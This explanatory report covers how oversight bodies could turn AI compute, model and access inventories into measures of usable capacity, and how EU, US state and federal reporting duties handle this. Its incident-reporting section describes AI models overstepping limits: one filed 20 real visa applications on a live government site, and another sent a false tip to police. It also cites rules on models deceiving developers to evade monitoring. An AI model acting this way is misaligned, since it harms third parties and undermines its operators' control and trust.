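# Reporting AI compute, models and access to oversight bodies as usable capacity

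## What is in an AI inventory, and why it needs translating

An AI inventory is a list of what an organization holds for building or using artificial intelligence: computer chips and time on them, trained models, and rights to use someone else's models. Governments have such holdings, as do companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models. Oversight bodies (the regulators, legislatures, audit offices, AI institutes and boards with a duty to supervise a developer or a government) receive parts of these lists. They can learn from them what exists, but not how much work the holder could get done, how difficult that work could be, or who would give the instructions. Working that out takes a series of conversions, most of which need a fact that is not on the list.

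### The three kinds of holding

Computing power, or "compute", is the easiest holding to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. It notes that chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share. An entry for compute might read "OpenAI, end of 2025, the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s". The H100 is a common AI chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison. The figure is an estimate from the research organization Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power behind this compute, about 1.9 gigawatts. The company owns very little of the hardware and rents the rest from cloud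 providers, so the same chip can appear on both its owner's list and its user's.

A legislator who reads "1.74 million" does not know what the chips are running, and the same amount of compute does not always produce the same level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the link between money and performance with two functions. An investment *i* buys a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and training with those operations produces a model of performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Both functions improve over time, the first because chips deliver more operations per dollar and the second because algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper distinguishes performance, a measured figure such as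 a model's error on a test set, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world, which may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict. An estimate of the compute behind a model therefore gives at best a rough idea of what the model can do.

An inventory might list a model such as Kimi K2.6, which was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in May 2026. It has one trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. At half a byte per weight, they fill a 500-gigabyte file. The file produces nothing until it is loaded onto chips, and its output then depends on how many chips there are. That output is measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a single rack of 72 recent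 Nvidia chips could write about 400,000 tokens a second with this model. All the chips of that generation in the world at the end of 2025 could have written 20 billion a second. The inventory entry would be the same in both cases. It also wouldn't show whether the tokens were any good, which can only be determined by testing the model.

Access rights are the least familiar holding, and probably the most important one for governments. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement with OpenAI that gives federal, state, local and tribal governments 50% off token-based use of ChatGPT models for 27 months. The agreement requires no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the offer covers its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that over one million government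 employees already have access to ChatGPT, and that about 23 million are now eligible. Access rights also vary in what they allow. OpenAI will approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, which is for cyber defenders, but entities must request Daybreak Red, which extends to advanced vulnerability research and exploit validation.

Neither party specified a volume for any of this, either in tokens per day or in reserved chips. An agency could hold the right for all 27 months and never use it. Anthropic's agreement with GSA has the same form, a 40% discount with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). In practice, budgets set the limit. Sterling Thomas is chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. He has observed that the daily token caps private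 companies now impose on their staff are reaching the federal government too (ExecutiveGov, *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*). Such a cap affects what an agency can do more than the number of eligible people does, and the announced terms don't mention one.

### Operations, speed and tokens

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP (floating point operation) is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A count of FLOP is an amount, like kilometres driven, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives an example of each. The European Union's threshold for the most capable models is an amount, 10²⁵ operations spent on training, whereas a US order that the White House revoked in 2025 included a speed threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for large clusters of chips. A cluster exactly at the US threshold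 would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, if every chip ran at its peak rate. Real chips fall well short of their peak, so the true time would be several times longer. Converting between the two figures therefore requires knowing how long the cluster runs and at what fraction of its peak rate.

The amount of compute also means different things for training and inference. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights. Sastry and colleagues call this the most compute-intensive part of development. Once training ends, the total compute used for it is fixed. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and it continues for as long as people use the model, often on many copies at once.

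Inference takes about two operations per token for each active weight, one multiplication and one addition. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, hence "active".) Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the estimate appeared in October 2025, has 50 to 300 billion active weights, so each token requires 100 to 600 billion operations. It also estimates that OpenAI performs around 10²⁵ operations of inference a day, which is roughly the European training threshold. The comparison is loose because the estimate assumes low-precision arithmetic, which chips do faster.

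Output is often limited by the speed of memory rather than arithmetic. A model first reads its whole input in parallel (prefill), then writes its output one token at a time (decoding). For each decoding step, the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again, along with stored intermediate results for all the text so far, so long inputs slow the output. Epoch AI's figure of 20 billion tokens a second is based on requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With the same chips and model, the figure falls to 6 billion for 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million for 128,000, a fortyfold drop. AI agents tend to work with long inputs, so an oversight body that applied the short-request figure to them would greatly overstate the number of agents the chips could run.

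### The chain from chips to directed work

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, with little human input. To estimate what a stock of chips could do through agents, an analyst has to go from chips to usable computing power, then to tokens, agents, completed tasks, and finally the people who direct the agents. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers most of these steps and shows the inputs involved.

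To estimate usable computing power, an analyst needs the number and type of chips, the share assigned to the purpose in question, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that real work achieves. Epoch AI started from the stock at that time, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, assigned 44% of them to inference, and assumed a utilization of 5% to 30%. The top of that utilization range is six times the bottom, and an ordinary chip inventory would not narrow it.

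Converting computing power to tokens requires knowing which model is running, how many active weights it has, and how long requests usually are. The hardware estimate gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI then made a second estimate from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software, comes to 20 trillion. The two estimates agree well enough that their combined median of 19 trillion is believable as an order of magnitude. There is also a good case for asking developers for token counts directly, since companies that bill by the token presumably know how many they sell.

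Converting tokens to agents requires an estimate of how many tokens an agent uses in an hour or a day of work, which greatly increases the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated capacity for 7 million "digital workers" (each equal to one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do), with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a range of about 750-fold.

The number of running agents does not give the number of completed tasks, because agents can fail. The analyst needs to know which tasks the model can do, how often it succeeds, and how much of the output somebody has to check or redo. Epoch AI says explicitly that its figure of 7 million does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees. There are many tasks the model cannot complete at all, however many chips are available.

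None of the technical figures show who directs the work. That requires records of accounts and permissions, which show who may start agents, how many at once, and with which safeguards on. The number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes how the company's own staff use Codex, its coding agent. By June 2026, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, spread over several agents in parallel.

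Not every holder has to start at the chips. One that has a model but rents hardware as needed starts at the second step. An agency with an access right buys tokens, so it can skip the earlier steps if it knows its budget, the token price and any cap.

### Three questions that need different measures

An oversight body may want to know whether a legal duty applies to a developer, how much a holding could do now, or how much it could do if the holder redirected everything it has. One number is unlikely to answer all three questions.

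Whether a duty applies usually depends on how much compute was used to train the model. This historical total suits the purpose because a rule needs a threshold that does not change when the company buys more chips, but it is close to useless for the other questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Such a rule treats a model that nobody runs the same as one running on a million chips, if both are just above the threshold.

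A holding's current capacity is a rate, such as tokens or tasks per day, reported with evidence of what the model can do. Calculating the rate requires knowing how much compute is serving the model now. The figure also needs a date because it quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025.

The answer to the redirection question is a ceiling. With 44% of its chips on inference, OpenAI could have a little more than doubled its inference by giving up all training and experiments. But most inference serves outside customers, and an overseer may care more about how much the developer could run for itself. A company that gives 5% of its compute to agents working for its own staff could multiply that share by twenty without acquiring a chip, and the total in its inventory would not change. The overseer therefore needs to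 know how compute is divided between uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such a breakdown, with separate lines for the stages of training, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. It rates the breakdown moderately to highly feasible because companies probably track their compute closely already, and says the main difficulty would be sorting the uses into categories.

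"Everything it has" is hard to define. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory sit inside parent companies with far larger fleets of chips, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so what a developer could use depends on contracts as well as hardware. A government that mainly holds access rights can use only as much as it can pay for and the supplier can deliver. Supply may well be the tighter limit, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain.

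### Two settings of oversight

A company supervised by a regulator knows most of the conversion factors and has commercial reasons to keep them private. It can look up its utilization, token counts and division of compute, but the regulator has only what the company files, as of the filing date. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that European authorities may receive information that is accurate when reported but misses the most consequential effects of agents, because most reporting happens before a product reaches the market. The regulator's problem here is mainly a lack of access to what the company knows, and a better reporting form could solve part of it.

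A legislature or auditor examining its own government has a different problem. The government may not have gathered the facts itself. The US government's public inventory lists "use cases", meaning purposes for which an agency uses AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 across 56 agencies, more than double the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly the same total but a much smaller rise. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting rather than any major change in use. The White House budget office, OMB, sets out the form that agencies fill in in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). The form has fields for the purpose, the vendor and the stage of development, but none for computing power, model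 version or volume of use, so an entry could represent one analyst's experiment or a chatbot available to ten thousand employees.

Auditors can see AI uses that the public inventory leaves out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on the IRS, found 126 active uses, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt as research. The public inventory excludes the Defense Department entirely, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report to Congress on that department, counts 378 use cases. These figures still count only uses, and auditors depend on what the agencies recorded. When GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

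A legislature can usually demand more of its own government than a regulator can demand of a company, but it may have to hear the answer in private, and members of the minority party can often only ask. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ranking members (the senior minority members) of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations, including vendor contracts and the retention of documents. Asking about contracts is sensible because they are the most likely place to find any limit on how much a government may use a model, or for what.

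## What regulators and legislatures are told today

Most reporting duties in force use training compute to decide who must report, and then require those developers to describe risks. The reports cover what a developer tested, what it found and what went wrong. They contain very little about how much work the developer's AI could currently do. Neither the European Union nor California requires a regular count of chips, tokens or running agents, and New York and Illinois largely followed California.

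### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires more numbers than the American state laws do. Since August 2025, a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this includes the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumed. The company hands it over only when the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Most of these figures describe a completed training run.

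Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which Article 51 presumes to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore uses training compute as a proxy for capability, though how well it predicts capability is open to dispute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

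In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose and how to add up their compute. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers can calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the average utilization. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilization, perform about 10²⁵ operations. Providers can also estimate compute from the model's size and training data with *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, and 17 trillion tokens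 would put it over.

A provider that uses the hardware method has to calculate its own utilization, which an overseer would also need in order to estimate capacity. But that figure applies only to one past training run, on the part of the company's chips that run used, so an overseer can't apply it to the chips that now serve users.

The Commission's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to reporting usable capacity. Besides training figures, its Model Documentation Form has an entry for the computation a model uses on a benchmark inference task, such as generating a set number of tokens, with a description of the task and hardware. If the AI Office also knew how much compute was serving the model, it could make a rough estimate of the tokens produced per day, but the Act does not require companies to report that amount. Most of the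 Act's duties also depend on a company placing the model on the market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, covers internal use. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times the European one. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

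No report has to include either number. The law has no equivalent of the European notification, so each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. It is collecting public comments on all three terms, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

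A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, plus a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

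The assessment results can describe real abilities. For example, a developer might report that its model failed most steps of a test on biological weapons. But each developer defines its own capability thresholds in a safety framework, which it must publish and review yearly, so a reader can't assume that two companies mean the same thing by a result.

The internal-use duty is the most relevant one for capacity. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential portal that takes both these summaries and incident reports.

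The statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could comply without mentioning how many agents it runs, how much compute they use or who directs them. If its internal use grew tenfold between two filings but it judged the risks unchanged, it could send much the same text. A regulator would have to ask for those facts separately, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand them.

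Cal OES must limit access to these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the legislature will receive an anonymized, aggregated report each year, but it will cover only incidents. Another clause lets Cal OES and the attorney general forward incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, but it does not list the internal-use summaries.

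Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the reporting form, they give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A large developer that fails to report, or commits other breaches, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

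The law is of little help to someone trying to oversee a government's use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

SB 53 contains one provision for surveying computing infrastructure, separate from developers' safety duties. It calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and the plan must include an analysis of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing platforms in California. This work depends on funding from the legislature.

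There is little public evidence so far on how the reporting works in practice. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer and twelve others published through the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is mainly a guide to implementing laws of this kind. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the basis for them, and public bodies check the claims. It treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how the state should sort incoming information about incidents. It also says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

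These recommended priorities are sensible, but they don't show whether the quarterly summaries have been useful. The study's contributors are also close to the system they discuss. One writer now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state's first annual incident report should provide better evidence.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, which moved it closer to California's law and gave rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The required frameworks, transparency reports and definition of catastrophic risk are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They therefore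 share the same weakness, since developers may describe abilities in terms they choose and don't have to provide a measure of capacity. The new office could perhaps ask for more through its rules.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

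Under Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, large developers will have to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The summaries are due every three months unless the agency agrees to another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In California, the developer sets any alternative schedule.

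The law also requires the risk summaries in public transparency reports to be machine-readable, which Wilson Sonsini points out neither of the other states does. This would make the summaries easier to collect and compare, although a set file format can't make two companies' tests comparable. Large developers must also undergo independent audits, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as unique among the three states. Starting in 2029, the agency will report yearly to the legislature and governor on anonymized incidents and recommended changes to the law.

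### The federal rules that covered computing clusters

The United States came close to having a regular report on computing power itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to have companies report their training activities, security measures, safety test results and who held the weights if they were developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies and other organizations with a large computing cluster were to report its existence, location and total computing power.

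The cluster threshold was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second at a single site, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision used to rate them. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. Companies would have notified it of activities above either threshold, including any planned for the next six months, and then answered its follow-up questions.

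The rule was not final when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, removing the basis for the reporting scheme. The scheme's two halves together would have given the government computing speeds and test results, which is more than any present American duty does. It could still have missed many chips, because a developer could have spread them over several smaller sites, each below the threshold.

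### Executive Order 14409 and the "covered frontier model"

President Trump's order, signed on 2 June 2026, instead calls for measuring ability directly, in one field. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

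Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government to assess a model under development and, if the model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. The order explicitly rules out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. Within days of the signing, OpenAI agreed to take part.

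Government testing is valuable because the government doesn't have to accept each developer's choice of benchmark. But the results are of limited use outside the executive branch, because the process is classified and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers without mentioning Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written to brief members of Congress, notes that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

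Even a legislator with full access to the assessments would learn only what a model can do. The order doesn't cover how many copies of the model the developer can run.

### Whether federal incident reporting is now mandatory

In mid-September 2026, the United States still had no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. An explainer from CNA described the rules that might apply in particular cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and state laws require notice when personal data leaks. A company that discovered alarming behaviour in testing might have had no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour caused neither a material cybersecurity incident nor a leak of personal data.

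In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's live website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded with a statement that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Axios first reported the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relayed the Axios report. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold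 (2026) called the statement the task force's first "action" and put the word in quotation marks.

The White House declared a duty to report incidents before there was a process for companies to do so. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing one. The next day three agencies, including the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026) describes these as voluntary in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It would be premature to call this a mandatory reporting system, because the accounts up to early November don't identify a statute, regulation or penalty behind the duty.

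The voluntary practices at least define a unit, the "control incident". This is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event doesn't count if an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. Near-misses have a separate category. Companies are also asked to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did.

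This is much broader than California's definition. The visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer says, but they injured nobody and would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident under SB 53. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting duty, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. That standard need not require any report to the state, so California could end up with less information.

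Any such system also depends on when the company notices an incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. California's SB 53 counts its 15-day reporting deadline from discovery, so even an incident that did qualify under the law could go unreported for two months without the company missing the deadline.

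Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability and require reports within seven days of discovering dangerous activity. Reportable activity would include evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Some members of Congress would then receive information about models' abilities by a deadline, which no current federal arrangement provides, but they would not learn how much of the model the company could run.

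### What US agencies report about their own AI

Federal agencies have published yearly inventories of their AI use cases since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. Under White House budget-office guidance from 2025, agencies also identify "high-impact" uses, broadly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A reader can therefore learn that an agency uses AI for something important, such as deciding who receives a benefit.

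The form has no field for computing power or volume of use, so an agency could increase its use of a model a hundredfold under an existing entry without changing what it files. If an agency split one entry into several, the number of use cases could also rise while total use fell. California has a similar list of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, which also counts systems.

The gap is widest in national security because the public inventory excludes the Defense Department. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may oversee related work on securing data centres and AI technology. But access for those staff could grow enormously without appearing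 in the public inventory, so committees would have to request the figures themselves.

The table sets out what each of these duties and programmes can tell an overseer.

| Duty or programme | Unit | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification above 10²⁵ operations | Training operations (quantity) | Do the stricter European duties apply to this model? |
| EU model documentation, on request | Parameters, training operations, energy; in the Code's form, also operations for a sample inference task (quantities) | How large is the model, and how much compute does its output take? |
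| California thresholds | Training operations and yearly revenue (quantities, which the developer need not report) | Does the state law apply to this developer? |
| State transparency reports | Risk assessments and test results (ability, in the developer's own terms) | Did the developer find dangerous abilities before release? |
| Internal-use summaries in California and Illinois | Descriptions of risk, with no set measure | What catastrophic risks does the developer see in its own use of its models? |
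| State incident reports | Events | What has gone seriously wrong? |
| Commerce Department proposal of 2024 (never in force) | Operations per second for clusters, training operations for models (quantities), plus safety test results | Where are the largest clusters, and how fast are they at their peak? |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber benchmark results (ability) | Are this model's cyber skills above the government's threshold? |
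| White House incident statement of October 2026 | Events, with the process still under design in mid-October | Has a model caused or suffered a security incident? |
| Federal agency inventories | Use cases (a count of purposes) | What does this agency use AI for? |

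## From chip counts to comparable computing power

In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s because more of the chips were powerful new models, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A regulator who received only chip counts would have missed part of the growth.

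Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, by October 2025. He was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI therefore counts these as 3 million chips in its sales data. Its own model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer.

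### One figure for a mixed fleet

The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. For a fleet with several types of chip, the total is

H100e = Σ (*n* × *r*) / *r*ₕ₁₀₀

where *n* is the number of chips of each type and *r* is that type's peak rate. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

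"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and many AI models work well with them. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate instead. This makes the chip look weaker next to chips with an 8-bit mode, even for work that needs 16 bits anyway. The rates are "dense" rates, but chip makers often advertise a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern.

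US export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), to decide which chips need a licence. Its formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The TPP formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, and then by the bit length. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, which takes the number from Nvidia's datasheet. That is 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast but the bit length doubles, so its TPP is the same.

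For most recent chips, dividing the TPP by 15,800 gives the H100e. The two units diverge when a chip is unusually fast at a precision other than 8 bits, because TPP uses the highest value at any bit length while H100e uses only 8-bit performance. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. It therefore counts as 2.5 H100e, but its TPP of 60,000 is 3.8 times the H100's. A reporting form should name the unit and the precision, because otherwise two honest companies could report figures 50% apart for the same chips.

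### The H20 and the limits of peak rate

Both units measure arithmetic, which can leave out other important features of a chip, such as memory bandwidth. For example, Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. The H20's commonly cited specifications are 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. It can do 85% less arithmetic per second than the H100, but its memory is faster.

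| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,400 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

The bandwidths of the other three chips come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the B200's 8-bit rate is half the 4-bit rate listed there. 100,000 H20s are equivalent to 15,000 H100s by peak rate and 119,000 by memory bandwidth. A fleet of 40,000 H100s, 10,000 B200s and 100,000 H20s comes to 78,000 H100e by peak rate, but is equivalent to 183,000 H100s by memory bandwidth.

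Which ratio is more accurate depends on the workload. To generate one token with a model of 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, a chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for that token, at two operations per weight, takes the H100 only 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 about 0.5. With a single user, both chips therefore spend nearly all their time fetching weights from memory, and the H20 is faster.

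Operators reduce the waiting by serving many requests together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request. Arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. In this simple calculation, the H20 is faster up to about 44 requests. Beyond that, the H100's lead grows until it is nearly seven times as fast with several hundred requests.

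Long inputs change the result again, because each request then has its own stored intermediate results, which the chip can't share between users. If every request had 5 gigabytes of them, memory would remain the bottleneck on both chips however many requests the operator combined. The H20 would keep its lead of about 20%, at least while writing. The H100 would be far ahead at reading the input, which is mostly arithmetic. Real systems spread models over several chips, which adds further limits. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) models the combined limits of arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (delays) to find how fast a system can write for a single user at a given cost per token.

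The H200 is a cleaner test than the H20 because it differs from the H100 only in memory. Its peak rate is the same, so it counts as exactly one H100e. Yet according to GMI Cloud, Nvidia claims the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a model of the size used above, at up to 1.9 times the H100's speed. That is a vendor's best case, but some of the gain must be real, because a chip with more memory can also hold more requests at once.

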